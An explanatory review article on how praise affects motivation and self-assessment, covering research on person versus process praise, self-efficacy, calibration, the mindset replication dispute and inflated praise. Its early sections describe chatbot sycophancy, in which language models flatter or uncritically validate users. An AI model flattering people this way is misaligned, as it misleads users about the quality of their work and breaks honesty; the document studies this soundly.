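# How praise from machines affects motivation and self-assessment

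## What is praise, and what could it change in the person praised?

Computers, robots and chatbots often praise their users' work, ideas or abilities. Since the 1990s, researchers in psychology and computer science have asked whether such praise changes how hard people try and what they think of themselves, and whether it has the same effects as praise from a person. Suppose a student pastes a history essay into a chatbot, which replies that the essay is exceptionally insightful. The student will probably be pleased, but we can't tell from this whether they will revise the essay or hand it in as it stands, or whether the grade will shock them.

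### What counts as praise

Praise is usually defined as a positive evaluation that one person makes of another's products, performances or attributes, by standards the evaluator takes to be valid. The psychologist David Kanouse and two colleagues proposed this definition in 1981. Henderlong and Lepper (2002) adopted it in their review of the field, *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, and distinguished praise from acknowledgement and encouragement. Acknowledgement, such as "That's right" or "You scored 90%", reports a result more or less neutrally. Encouragement, such as "You can do it!", concerns future performance and often follows a poor result.

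*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) applies the 1981 definition to AI and adds two distinctions that chatbots make necessary, separating praise from agreement and from validation. A chatbot agrees if it shares a student's view of what caused a war. If it replies "I understand why you feel that way" to a complaint about a teacher, it validates a feeling without evaluating anyone. A reply can praise an argument warmly and still dispute its conclusion, or accept the conclusion without a compliment.

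It is less clear whether telling someone they are correct counts as praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues score "That's correct" as the mildest level of praise, but Henderlong and Lepper would not count it. The stricter definition seems better for studying the effects of praise, because learning that an answer is right gives a student useful information even without a compliment.

Praise also differs in its target. "You're brilliant" is person praise, "You thought this through" is process praise, and "That's a strong argument" is outcome praise, as is "exceptionally insightful" when it describes the essay. The distinction goes back to *Person Versus Process Praise and Criticism* (Kamins and Dweck, 1999), in which 64 kindergarten children acted out classroom tasks with dolls. A teacher doll praised each success, telling some children "You're really good at this" and others "You must have tried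 really hard". After three successes, the children rated themselves almost identically (an average of 3.90 after person praise and 3.95 after process praise). They then acted out mistakes, ending with a Lego house that had no windows. Self-ratings fell to 2.19 in the person-praise group but only to 3.26 in the process-praise group, and the children who had heard person praise were less likely to choose to return to a task that had gone wrong. The difference between these groups appeared only after the mistakes. The study had no unpraised group, so it cannot show how praise compares with no praise. Its outcome praise, "That's the right way to do it", is also close to mere acknowledgement.

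### Chatbots and sycophancy

Recent chatbots run on large language models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then commonly adjust them using people's ratings of their answers, so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. One by-product is sycophancy, which *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines as a tendency to validate, amplify or go along with what users assert, excessively or uncritically. The word comes from human courtiers and subordinates, who flatter because they want something. The paper traces sycophancy in language models to training data, the training objective and design choices. A chatbot can therefore flatter, in the sense of praising without regard to whether the praise is deserved, without having a motive. It also usually does so in private, with no bystanders to laugh at the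 flattery.

Only some chatbot praise is flattery (Vennemeyer and colleagues judged praise excessive in 12% to 32% of replies, depending on the model), and sycophancy can also take other forms, such as agreeing with the user. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of a chatbot. Its manner was either complimentary or neutral, and it either changed its position to match the participant's opinion or kept a balanced view. Changing position increased perceived authenticity and trust when the chatbot was neutral, but reduced both when it was complimentary. Comparing one "sycophantic" chatbot with one plain chatbot would have missed this reversal. However, the complimentary manner combined explicit praise with validation and a warmer, less formal style, and the outcome was trust rather than motivation or self-knowledge.

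### Trying harder and feeling more able

Effort is the easiest outcome to observe, and can be measured in minutes spent, problems attempted or drafts written. Persistence is effort that continues after a setback. Intrinsic motivation is willingness to do a task for its own sake, and researchers often measure it by leaving people free to stop and seeing how long they continue. A student who keeps writing in the hope of another compliment is extrinsically motivated, and that motivation may disappear when the compliments stop. Henderlong and Lepper therefore recommend measuring intrinsic motivation later and in a different setting, when no more praise is available.

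The remaining outcomes are beliefs. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can succeed at a particular task. Self-assessment is broader and includes judgements of one's ability, character or finished work. Praise could improve performance by raising self-efficacy and therefore effort, but any of these steps can fail.

Beck and Schmidt (2015) tested the middle link directly in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*. They gave 74 working adults 25 minutes to divide between picking stocks and solving maths problems, with a bonus for a high combined score. After a practice round on the stocks, they falsely told some participants that they had scored 46 points out of 50, and told the others 22. The higher score raised self-efficacy for the stock task by an effect size d of 0.70 (d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard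 deviation). It also reduced the time people set aside for that task from 11.56 minutes to 10.16, a d of −0.50, which left more time for maths.

Reducing effort after good news is reasonable, and Beck and Schmidt argue that it often helps. In an earlier study, they followed undergraduates through a maths test. The more confident the students felt, the less time they spent on a problem when time was short, and the more they spent when it was plentiful. Spending less time raised overall scores for students who had been taking too long and lowered them for those who were already rushing. So whether a drop in effort after good news is harmful depends on what else the person had to do and whether the news was true. The experiment with false scores didn't test compliments, so it shows only what a boost in confidence can do, however it comes about.

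Psychologists have argued for two decades about whether self-efficacy improves motivation and performance. Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke, in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), cited nine meta-analyses in which self-efficacy was associated with higher motivation and better performance. Vancouver and Kendall, in *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context* (2006), followed 63 undergraduates through five exams. Students who were more confident than their classmates did better, but when a given student felt more confident than usual, that student's motivation and exam score tended to be lower. These results are compatible because able students have good reason to be confident, so a comparison across people partly reflects ability. The comparison within one person is more relevant to praise, because a compliment changes how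 able a student feels without immediately changing the student's ability.

Confidence can also rise without increasing effort. *Overconfidence in Initial Self-Efficacy Judgments* describes an experiment in which people given positive expectations about a complex decision task became overconfident about their choices, but tried no harder and performed no better than people given negative expectations. Mildly negative expectations did increase effort.

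### Measuring overconfidence

Calibration is the match between how well people think they did and how well they did. The simplest measure of it is a subtraction:

bias = average confidence − proportion correct

A positive bias means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. Suppose a student expects to get 80% of the questions right on a history test and gets 60%, a bias of +20 percentage points. A chatbot then praises the student's work, and on the next test the student expects 90% and gets 65%, a bias of +25 points. The student's score rose by 5 points, but the expected score rose by 10, so the student also became more overconfident. A researcher who recorded only scores or only bias would miss one of these changes.

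Greater confidence can improve calibration. A timid student who expects 50% and gets 65% has a bias of −15 points, and praise that raised the expectation to 65% would remove the error. Calibration is harder to measure for essays, because they have no proportion correct. Researchers have to compare the student's estimate of the grade with grades from markers who do not know which students received praise.

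Bias also doesn't measure whether people can tell which of their answers are wrong, which matters to anyone revising for an exam. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call this ability sensitivity and warn that researchers often confuse it with bias. Imagine two students who each answer 12 of 20 questions correctly. One reports 80% confidence in every answer. The other reports 100% for the 12 right answers and 50% for the 8 wrong ones, which also averages 80%. Both have a bias of +20 points, but only the second can tell which answers to look at again. Praise that raised confidence by the same amount on every answer would increase bias and leave sensitivity unchanged.

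Measuring sensitivity by correlating confidence with correctness can be misleading. Fleming and Lau give the example of a very modest person who rates every answer "low confidence". By this measure, that person would seem unable to judge their own answers, when they may only be shy. Sensitivity also tends to look better on easy tasks than on hard ones, so if praise improved performance, it could appear to improve self-knowledge too. Fleming and Lau recommend a measure that compares a person's sensitivity with the best possible at their level of performance.

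### Three comparisons in one question

The two history tests don't show that praise caused the change. The second test may have been easier, or the student may have studied. The question of whether praise from machines affects people also combines three comparisons: praise versus no praise, praise from a machine versus praise from a person, and deserved versus undeserved praise.

To learn what praise adds, an experimenter needs a comparison group that gets the same information and attention without the compliment. Henderlong and Lepper describe a 1976 experiment in which praised children later spent more time drawing than unpraised ones, but the experimenter had deliberately ignored the unpraised children while they drew. In a second study by the same researchers, the experimenter showed interest in the unpraised children's drawings, and the difference in drawing time was no longer significant.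 Compliments can also contain facts, as in "You did better than the average student", and if such a compliment motivates people, the fact may be the reason. The timing of the measurement matters too, since Henderlong found in 2000 that praise could have no effect on children's behaviour in the laboratory but a striking one in their classrooms several weeks later.

Comparing praise from a machine with praise from a person takes four groups, with praise and a neutral comment from each source. Suppose people work for 12 minutes after praise from a teacher and 10 after a neutral comment from the teacher, but 9 minutes after praise from a chatbot and 7 after a neutral comment from the chatbot. Praise has added 2 minutes in both cases, so the 3-minute gap between teacher and chatbot comes from how people respond to the source in general. The experimenter must also choose what to vary. Keeping the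 words identical and changing only the source label, meaning what recipients are told about who or what wrote them, tests the effect of a belief. Letting a real teacher and a real chatbot each respond in their own way is closer to ordinary life, but then the amount of praise, its wording and its speed all change together.

Whether praise is deserved depends on the person as well as the work. Vennemeyer and colleagues treat a contribution as warranting more praise the further it exceeds what one would expect of the person, so "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum but not an engineer who has solved the same one. Praise can also be inflated, meaning stronger than the performance merits. Corpus and Good (2020), in *The Effects of Praise on Children’s Intrinsic Motivation Revisited*, give the example "That's an incredibly beautiful drawing." An experiment comparing deserved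 and undeserved praise needs an independent grade for each piece of work, and must then assign praise at random among people whose work is equally good. Otherwise the people who receive deserved praise are simply the more able ones.

A study of praise should also ask recipients whether they believed it. Corpus and Good cite research in which children who thought their parents' praise overstated or understated their performance had more depression and lower achievement. Those results are about the children's own judgment of the praise, which may differ from an independent marker's. There is little reason to expect an undeserved compliment to affect a student who believes it in the same way as one who doesn't.

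## How does praise from people affect motivation?

The evidence on whether praise motivates children is mixed, although most parents assume that it does. Dweck (1999), in *Caution–Praise Can Be Dangerous*, reported that 85% of the parents in one study thought they needed to praise their children's intelligence. Henderlong and Lepper cite classroom observations from 1974 in which pupils who received more praise gave up on tasks sooner, checked the teacher's eyes more often and answered in a questioning tone. The praise may have made them hesitant, or their teachers may have praised them because they were already hesitant. Only experiments can separate these explanations, and the experiments have had mixed results too.

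### Information and control

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, suggests why the same compliment might help one person and harm another. According to the theory, people need to feel competent and to feel autonomous, which means acting by their own choice. When a task meets both needs, they enjoy it for its own sake, which is called intrinsic motivation. A student who hears "Your argument is clear" learns something about their competence, which should raise intrinsic motivation. But the student may also hear the compliment as pressure to keep pleasing the teacher. The reason for writing then seems to lie outside the student, and intrinsic motivation should fall. Deci and Ryan therefore predict that praise has no general effect and that its influence depends on whether the recipient experiences it mainly as information about their competence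 or as control.

In a 1980 experiment by Thane Pittman and colleagues, the experimenter told some adults who were solving puzzles that they were doing really well compared with most participants. Others heard that they were doing really well and that, if they kept it up, the experimenter would be able to use their data. In a later free period, the first group spent more time on the puzzles than the second group or people who had received no feedback. A 1983 experiment by Ryan and two colleagues used a smaller difference in wording. "You did very well on that one" raised motivation above that of a group without feedback, but not when "just as you should" was added.

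Controlling praise did not lower motivation below that of the unpraised group in either experiment, contrary to the theory. Henderlong and Lepper suggest that the sentences used may have been too mild. Praise did have harmful effects in two studies of children. In 1988, Kast and Connor found that controlling praise for solving puzzles left children less interested than no feedback did. In 1984, Leann Birch and colleagues spent four weeks getting preschoolers to drink kefir, a yoghurt-like drink. Some children received snacks and film tickets for drinking it, and others were told "You're a really good taster. Good job." Both groups ended up liking kefir less than at the start, while children whose rewards did not depend on drinking it liked it more. Praise usually comes as a surprise, so it feels less like something given in exchange for the act, but these children had probably come to expect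 it after four weeks of the same compliment for the same act.

Henderlong and Lepper note a weakness in the theory. It is often hard to say in advance whether a sentence of praise is informational or controlling, and a researcher who decides after seeing the results can make any result fit.

### The average effect

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies of rewards and intrinsic motivation. Positive feedback, which the paper also calls verbal reward, increased the time people chose to spend on a task when free to stop (d = 0.33) and the interest they reported in it (d = 0.31). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.33 means that the average praised person scores higher than about 63% of unpraised people. Other rewards, given for taking part in a task, finishing it or doing it well, reduced the time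 people chose to spend on it (d = −0.40, −0.36 and −0.28 respectively).

Verbal rewards led both children and college students to report more interest in the task, but only the college students went on to spend more free time on it. It isn't clear which measure to trust for the children. They may have enjoyed the task more without wanting to repeat it, or they may have said what they thought a friendly adult wanted to hear.

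This meta-analysis was part of a long dispute, mainly about tangible rewards such as money and prizes. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in 1994 that rewards do little damage to intrinsic motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) replied in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* that the 1994 analysis was seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect. Both sides found that praise had a positive effect on average.

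Henderlong and Lepper doubt that researchers should average the results of such different procedures, since compliments that help and compliments that harm can cancel out and leave a small number that describes neither. Many of the compliments also contained facts. In a 1979 experiment by Judith Harackiewicz, high-school students who were told that they had found more hidden figures in a puzzle than the average student were more motivated afterwards than students who were told nothing, but a plain score sheet might have had the same effect. The average of 0.33 is therefore best read as the effect of good news about one's performance, usually delivered kindly.

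### When praise helps

In 2002, Henderlong and Lepper listed the conditions under which praise works, rather than asking whether it works at all. The first condition is sincerity, because little else about a compliment matters if the child dismisses it. They found almost no direct experiments on this and relied mostly on argument. Very general praise is easy to reject because the child can think of a counterexample. A child who has just stolen cookies, for instance, knows that "You're such an angel" is false. Effusive praise can also arouse suspicion, and in studies of expert human tutors, the least effective tutors praised most effusively. Children younger than about seven tend to take compliments literally, so insincerity may matter less to them, although some psychologists dispute this.

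Self-determination theory supplies the second condition, autonomy. Praise should also make people feel competent, preferably without ranking them against others. Corpus, Ogle and Love-Geiger (2006) compared social-comparison praise, which tells children they did better than their peers, with mastery praise, which tells them they have learned to do the task. Children aged nine to eleven solved puzzles and then did a second task without clear feedback. Motivation fell among those given social-comparison praise and rose among those given mastery praise. Children who have learned to judge success by rank cannot tell how well they did without a ranking.

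Praise also sets a standard. A child who hears "Great! I like the way you are sorting by shape" learns what good work consists of, and in a study from the 1970s children who heard this performed better than children who heard only "Great!" or no praise. Corpus and Good cite a 2004 field experiment in primary-school maths lessons in which pupils spent more time on task and thought better of their own ability after specific praise than after general praise. Inflated praise can set the standard too high, which may leave a child worrying about having to be incredible again next time.

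Culture may change several of these effects. In the United States, older children tend to think that a person who needs to work hard must lack ability. Chinese students in a 1994 study by Farideh Salili and Kit-Tai Hau thought that effort and ability go together, so praise for hard work was less likely to sound like an insult. Teachers in China and Japan also praise rarely, which may be why their praise is effective. Steven Heine and colleagues found in 1998 that Canadian students persisted longer after hearing they had succeeded, while Japanese students persisted longer after hearing they had failed. Nearly all the experiments in Henderlong and Lepper's review took place in the United States, so given these differences, their list of conditions may not apply in other cultures.

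In research on chatbots, Vennemeyer and colleagues based their measure of excessive praise on the list, but left out autonomy because they reasoned that users generally don't think an AI praises them for strategic reasons. If they are right, one of the ways human praise backfires may be weaker when the praise comes from a machine. The kefir experiment is a reason for some caution, since praise there seems to have done harm by becoming routine, and a chatbot's praise can become routine too.

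### Praise for intelligence and praise for effort

The remaining condition concerns attributions, the causes people give for their successes and failures. Someone who blames a failure on low ability has less reason to try harder next time than someone who blames it on too little effort. Praise might teach people to explain their failures in either way.

In early experiments, praise for ability worked better than praise for effort. In 1983 Dale Schunk praised third graders over several sessions, telling some "You're good at this" and others "You've been working hard". The children praised for ability learned more and had higher self-efficacy. In 1987 Richard Koestner and two colleagues found similarly that college students spent more free time on puzzles after praise for ability. Both experiments ended while the participants were still succeeding, so neither could show what would happen once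 the work went badly.

*Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) reports experiments in which children were praised and then experienced a failure. The first experiment had 128 fifth graders, aged 10 to 12, from one school in a small midwestern town and two in a large northeastern city. Each child worked with an experimenter in an empty classroom on Raven's matrices, problems that involve picking the piece that completes a visual pattern. The experimenter taught the child one strategy for solving them, then gave the child four minutes to work on ten. Whatever the real score, the experimenter told every child that they had done very well and solved at least 80% of the problems they answered. The experimenter also told 41 children "You must be smart at these problems" and another 41 "You must have worked hard at these problems".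 The other 46 heard nothing more.

The children then chose what kind of problem they would like next. Three of the four options were for problems they could expect to do well on, such as "problems that are pretty easy, so I'll do well". The fourth was for problems they would learn a lot from, even if they wouldn't look so smart. Each child put the answer sheet in an unmarked envelope so that the experimenter wouldn't see the choice.

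Whatever they chose, all the children next got ten problems suited to seventh graders. The experimenter told them they had done "a lot worse" and had solved no more than half of those they answered. On scales from 1 to 6, the children rated how much they had enjoyed the problems, how well they had done, and how much they would like to take the problems home. They also turned a disk of overlapping coloured papers to show how much they blamed their mistakes on lack of effort, ability or time. The final ten problems were as easy as the first set, so a change in score between the two could show how the children had reacted to failing.

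Across the six experiments in the paper, children praised for intelligence cared more about performing well and less about learning than children praised for effort. After the failure, those praised for intelligence persisted less, enjoyed the task less, blamed their ability more and solved fewer problems. They were also more likely to describe intelligence as fixed. Dweck writes in *The Perils and Promises of Praise*, an ASCD article for educators, that almost 40% of the children praised for intelligence overstated their scores when reporting them to pupils elsewhere, compared with about 13% of those praised for effort.

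In the same article Dweck concludes that praise for intelligence brings "a short burst of pride, followed by a long string of negative consequences." The 1998 experiment does not quite support that, because every child in it was praised. Even the 46 children in the control group were told "Wow, you did very well on these problems." The experiment therefore can't show whether praising a child's intelligence is worse than saying nothing.

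Kamins and Dweck's study of person and process praise also lacked a comparison with neutral feedback. Henderlong added one in experiments in 2000, using sentences such as "You finished both puzzles". Preschoolers solved puzzles, heard person praise, process praise or neutral feedback, and then failed at another puzzle. Several weeks later, in their ordinary classrooms, the process-praise group showed the most interest in the puzzles and the neutral group the least. Among older primary-school children, process praise again raised motivation above the neutral level, while person praise lowered it for girls and made no difference for boys. Person praise such as "You're a great puzzle-solver" therefore seems harmless or even useful for four-year-olds, but a risk for some children a few years older.

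Later work has mostly favoured process praise over person praise. *Effects of person versus process praise on student motivation* (Haimovitz and Corpus, 2011) extended the comparison to 111 college students, who solved puzzles with person praise, process praise or no praise and then failed. Corpus and Good count the results in favour of process praise. They also cite a 2010 experiment by Shannon Zentall and Bradley Morris, in which kindergarten children heard a mixture of the two kinds. The children's motivation was better when the share of process praise was higher, and even one person compliment in four reduced their persistence.

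Evidence from homes also supports this, but it is weaker. In a 2018 study by Elizabeth Gunderson and colleagues, toddlers whose parents used more process praise did better at school in fourth grade. These parents probably differ from other parents in many other ways, so the praise may not be the cause.

Effort praise also has drawbacks. Adolescents can hear "You worked so hard" as a consolation prize, and the compliment seems to work mainly for students who think that effort and ability go together. Corpus and Good therefore recommend praising strategy over sheer effort. Henderlong and Lepper also caution that earlier praise for working hard may not help much when a child works hard and still fails.

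### The replication dispute

Dweck's research on praise became part of a larger theory about mindsets, people's beliefs about whether ability can change. The theory predicts that people with a growth mindset, who think it can, cope better with failure. *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things, and that's how we get hard things done* (Yue Li and Timothy Bates, 2019) is the most direct challenge to the praise experiments. It reports three studies with a total of 624 Chinese children aged 9 to 13, including close repetitions of Mueller and Dweck's procedure. The studies found little or no support for the idea that a growth mindset helps children respond to failure or do better at school. The difference in country might explain this, given how Chinese students think about effort. But proponents of a theory about how children interpret failure should say where it doesn't apply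 before they see the results.

Other critics have tested programmes that teach students a growth mindset. In a meta-analysis covering some 57,000 students, Victoria Sisk and colleagues (2018) found an average effect on school achievement of only d = 0.08. Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne (2023) found an average effect of d = 0.05 across 63 studies, which was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

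Defenders of the theory reply that the programmes are meant for struggling students, so an average over all students is the wrong test. In a national American experiment with about 12,000 ninth graders, David Yeager, Dweck and colleagues (2019) found that an online programme lasting less than an hour raised the grades of lower-achieving students by 0.10 grade points. Elizabeth Tipton and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the critics' data and found meaningful benefits in the groups the programmes were designed to help.

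Most of this argument has little bearing on praise. Teaching children that the brain can grow is different from praising them, and the lesson could have a tiny effect on a year's grades even if "You must be smart" does discourage children for the next ten minutes. Li and Bates's results do bear directly on praise, and they are a good reason to be less confident in the 1998 findings than Dweck is in her article for educators. Results from several laboratories support the direction of the difference between person and process praise, but its size and duration are much less certain.

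### When feedback lowers performance

Feedback can also affect motivation and performance differently. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, pooled 607 effect sizes from experiments that gave people feedback on their performance. The average effect was positive (d = 0.41), but more than a third of the feedback interventions made performance worse. The harm did not depend simply on whether the feedback was positive or negative, so harsh criticism can't explain it. Feedback that included praise helped less than feedback without it.

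Kluger and DeNisi explain this by where feedback directs attention, which can be to the details of a task, the task as a whole, or the self. On their theory, feedback becomes less effective as attention moves from the task towards the self. A student who reads "Your second paragraph needs a date" thinks about the paragraph, while one who reads "You're a brilliant historian" may start thinking about themselves and have less attention left for the essay. This explanation fits the advantage of process praise over person praise, and it doesn't require children to hold any theory of intelligence.

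Roy Baumeister and colleagues had similarly found in 1990 that praise can hurt skilled performance. Male undergraduates did a driving-skills task, and the experimenter said "Very good!" whenever they reached a target score. In the stretch after each compliment, their scores fell well below their own average. Female undergraduates' scores also fell when the praise concerned something irrelevant, such as their appearance, or came at random moments, which suggests that the drop was not just a return to normal after an unusually good run. The researchers concluded that praise makes people self-conscious, which disrupts skills that normally run without much thought. When the task was sorting cards, which takes effort but little skill, praise improved performance.

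## How does praise from people change a person's view of their own ability?

Praise can raise people's opinion of their ability, but often only weakly, and some compliments may lower it. Albert Bandura, who introduced the idea of self-efficacy in 1977, named four sources people use to judge their ability: their own successes and failures, how others get on, what people tell them, and bodily signs such as a racing heart. Praise belongs to the third source, which he called verbal persuasion.

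Bandura thought persuasion was weaker than success because words give people no experience of their own to rely on. A student who has solved ten equations has good evidence that they can solve an eleventh, but one who has only heard "You're good at these" has to trust the teacher's judgment, and a few wrong answers may end that trust. He also thought it was easier to talk people out of confidence than into it. People who believe they can't do something tend to avoid it, so they never find out that they were wrong.

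Henderlong and Lepper suggest that children may accept praise only when it fits what they already believe. If so, children who think badly of themselves, whom adults most want to persuade, are the most likely to reject it. Henderlong and Lepper also cite a 1982 study in which primary-school children who received more praise rated their own ability higher, but able children probably earn more praise anyway. Schunk's experiment is better evidence that praise affects how children see their ability. Praise for ability raised self-efficacy more than praise for effort did, but the children were succeeding at the time, so the praise agreed with their experience.

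### How praise can imply low ability

In 1978 the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer introduced a scenario in which praise seems to do the opposite of what the speaker intends. Binser and Försterling (2004), in *Paradoxe Auswirkungen von Lob und Tadel* ("Paradoxical effects of praise and blame"), describe a typical version. Two pupils solve the same easy maths problem. The teacher tells one of them "You did that very well, excellent!" and tells the other only that the solution is right. When researchers ask what the teacher thinks of the pupils, people tend to say the teacher considers the praised one less able. After a failure, a pupil whom the teacher scolds seems more able than one who hears a neutral comment.

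Meyer explained this as a chain of reasoning:

1. Both pupils got the same result, but the teacher praised only one.
2. People praise success mainly when they put it down to effort, so the teacher probably thinks the praised pupil tried harder.
3. A pupil who needs more effort to get the same result has less ability.
4. The teacher therefore thinks the praised pupil has less ability, and a teacher who knows the pupils is probably right.

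The third step amounts to subtracting effort from the result to estimate ability. Suppose result = ability + effort and both pupils score 10. If the teacher seems to credit the praised pupil with 6 points of effort and the other pupil with 3, the praised pupil's ability comes out at 4 points and the other's at 7.

In most studies of the paradox, participants answer questions about imaginary pupils. In an experiment by Meyer, Mittag and Engler (1986), which Henderlong and Lepper describe, pairs of adults acted as learners themselves, and two people working for the experimenter acted as teachers. The learners first took a test so that the teachers would have an estimate of their ability. They then worked on a related task, and both were told that their solutions were correct. Both teachers also praised one learner, with comments such as "I'm very pleased", but not the other. The praised learners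 typically came to believe that they had done badly on the first test and felt worse, while the unpraised learners typically believed that they had done well on it and felt better.

Praise had this effect in a fairly unusual situation. The teachers knew something about the learners' ability that the learners were unsure of, so the learners had a reason to look for clues in what the teachers said. Each learner could also compare the two sets of comments. Henderlong and Lepper point out that someone alone with a teacher might interpret praise differently, and that two children in a real classroom will rarely perform identically and then get different feedback with only each other present.

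Evidence from ordinary lessons is mixed. Kaspar and Stelz (2013), in *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame*, cite a 1981 study by Tacke and Linder that lasted twelve lessons. Pupils who were not praised for their answers on memory tasks came to think better of their memory, unlike pupils who were praised for the same answers. The change didn't extend to other abilities, such as creativity. Hofer and Pikowsky looked for this paradoxical effect in naturalistic teaching situations in 1988 and did not find it.

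### Who draws the inference

Many adults don't reason in the way Meyer described. Binser and Försterling report that 43% to 80% of adults showed the paradox in earlier studies, with an average of 64%. To find out what the others were thinking, they asked 96 university students why a teacher might treat two pupils differently. In the scenario, both pupils solved an easy task and failed a hard one. The teacher praised one for the success and scolded the other for the failure, so the results concern praise and blame together.

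Students who attributed the teacher's behaviour to the pupils' ability thought the teacher rated the scolded pupil's ability 4.57 points higher than the praised pupil's on a nine-point scale. Among students who attributed it to the teacher's liking or mood, the difference was −0.13 points, and they took the praise to mean that the teacher liked the pupil. The average gap in ability ratings was 3.21 points when the researchers asked about ability first, but only 0.88 when they asked about liking first. This makes it doubtful that people routinely infer low ability from praise when nobody has asked them to think about ability.

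Researchers also disagree about how the inference works. In 1985 Manfred Hofer told participants that both pupils had made the same effort, which should have blocked Meyer's second step. Participants still thought the scolded pupil was more able. Hofer proposed that people infer low expectations directly from praise, because teachers praise results that exceed their expectations. An engineer who hears "Great job" for solving a simple sum could feel insulted in this way without thinking about effort. Kaspar and Stelz judge that Meyer's explanation has more experimental support.

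It is also unclear which tasks produce the paradox most strongly. Binser and Försterling write that it appears especially with easy tasks, while Kaspar and Stelz write that difficult tasks strengthen it, because effort matters little in simple ones. Both claims are plausible, since praise for an easy success is more surprising, and effort explains more of a success at a hard task.

Age makes a clearer difference. Until they are about eight or nine, most children think that the praised pupil is more able. They tend to assume that hardworking children are smart, and only later come to see that effort can make up for a lack of ability. Among 141 people aged 11 to 96, Kaspar and Stelz found that age made no difference to how far people's judgments went in the paradoxical direction.

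Schoneveld and Brummelman (2023), in *You did incredibly well!*, tested 63 Dutch children aged 10 to 13, who were old enough to make the inference. The children read about pairs of pupils who had each answered 7 out of 10 questions correctly. When the teacher told one pupil "You did well!" and gave the other no praise, 76% of the children thought the praised pupil was less smart. When the teacher told one pupil "You did well!" and the other "You did INCREDIBLY well!", 79% thought the second pupil was less smart. Some children explained that the praised pupil had worked harder, as Meyer would expect, and others said that this pupil usually did worse, as Hofer would expect. The children had to choose between the two pupils, so the percentages measure how many leaned one way, but not how large a difference they imagined.

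### The virtual-classroom experiments

A child might draw this conclusion about a classmate in a story without drawing it about themselves. *Does teacher praise make children feel less smart?* (2026) reports two experiments, with 212 and 225 children aged 7 to 13, in which children received the praise themselves. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before running them. Each child entered a virtual-reality classroom, where the child and a virtual classmate did equally well on a task. The teacher then praised the child, the classmate, both or neither.

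The researchers had expected praise to make children feel less smart, but they found no evidence that it did, or that praised children thought the teacher considered them less smart. They also found no sign that praise had agitated the children when they measured heart rate, blushing and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. In the second experiment, children seemed to take praise to mean that the teacher liked them. Binser and Försterling's students also did not show the paradox when they explained praise this way.

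Several differences between the studies could explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. The youngest children in the virtual classroom were seven, an age at which children usually take praise as a sign of high ability, and their responses could have hidden an opposite reaction among the older children. The children had also just done the task and had their own impression of how hard it was, while readers of a story have only the teacher's words to judge by. Finally, the adults in the 1986 experiment knew that their teachers had tested them. A child who assumed that a virtual teacher knew nothing about their ability would have had no reason to take its praise as a judgment of that ability.

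The 2026 experiments are the stronger evidence on how praise affects children's views of themselves. They were large, and the researchers fixed their predictions in advance and questioned the children who had received the praise. The results don't rule out a small effect, or a larger one in adults who know that an expert has already assessed them. But a teacher probably has little reason to fear that an ordinary "Well done" will make a pupil feel stupid.

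### Inflated praise

Adults tend to give more inflated praise, which adds a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect" to ordinary praise, to children with low self-esteem, who seem to need praise most. Self-esteem is a person's overall sense of their own worth, so it is broader than self-efficacy. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) studied this tendency in *That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!* In one experiment, adults gave twice as much inflated praise to children with low self-esteem as to children with high self-esteem, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Being Called "Incredibly Good" Is Bad for Children*. A second study, of 114 parents with their own children, found the same tendency.

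Teachers can show a similar bias. Schoneveld and Brummelman asked 106 primary-school teachers what they would tell imaginary pupils who had got one of the highest grades in the class. Inflated praise made up 23% of the praise for pupils from poor families and 14% of the praise for pupils from rich ones. Most teachers treated the two groups alike, but 18% gave more inflated praise to the poorer pupils and 4% gave them less. The teachers were also more likely to attribute the poorer pupils' success to hard work. Inflated praise could make classmates think the poorer pupils are less smart, even if it doesn't make those pupils feel less smart.

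Pacific Standard's *For Kids With Low Self-Esteem, Excessive Praise Has Unintended Consequences* describes how Brummelman and colleagues tested the effect of inflated praise on children. The researchers asked children to copy Van Gogh's *Wild Roses* and told them that a famous painter would assess their drawings. Each child then received a note, supposedly from the painter, that called the drawing "beautiful", called it "incredibly beautiful" or did not comment on it. Next, the children chose between easy and difficult pictures to copy, knowing that they might make many mistakes on the difficult ones but would learn a lot.

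Inflated praise led children with low self-esteem to choose fewer difficult pictures and children with high self-esteem to choose more. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that such praise sets a high standard, which threatens children who doubt they can meet it but encourages more confident children to try. The experiment measured the children's choices, but not what they thought of their drawing ability. A child could believe the praise and still choose an easy picture to protect a new reputation for drawing well.

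Milder praise may avoid this problem. In *Parental praise and children's exploration*, Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022) had children aged 8 to 12 copy lines in virtual reality without seeing what they had drawn. The children learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, so after a failure they had to try a different movement. Halfway through, some children heard "You did well!" from a parent, which counted as modest praise. Others heard the inflated version, "You did incredibly well!", and the rest heard no compliment. Among children with lower self-esteem, modest praise led to more varied attempts after failure than no praise did, but inflated praise did not. Modest praise made children with higher self-esteem vary their attempts less. The effects were small.

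One compliment from a stranger may matter less than years of compliments from a parent. BOLD's *The delicate art of raising children's self-esteem* describes two ways inflated praise might affect a child over time. The child may feel proud at first, then lose self-esteem as setbacks make the praise seem impossible to live up to. Or the child may believe the praise and become narcissistic, which means feeling superior to others and entitled to their admiration.

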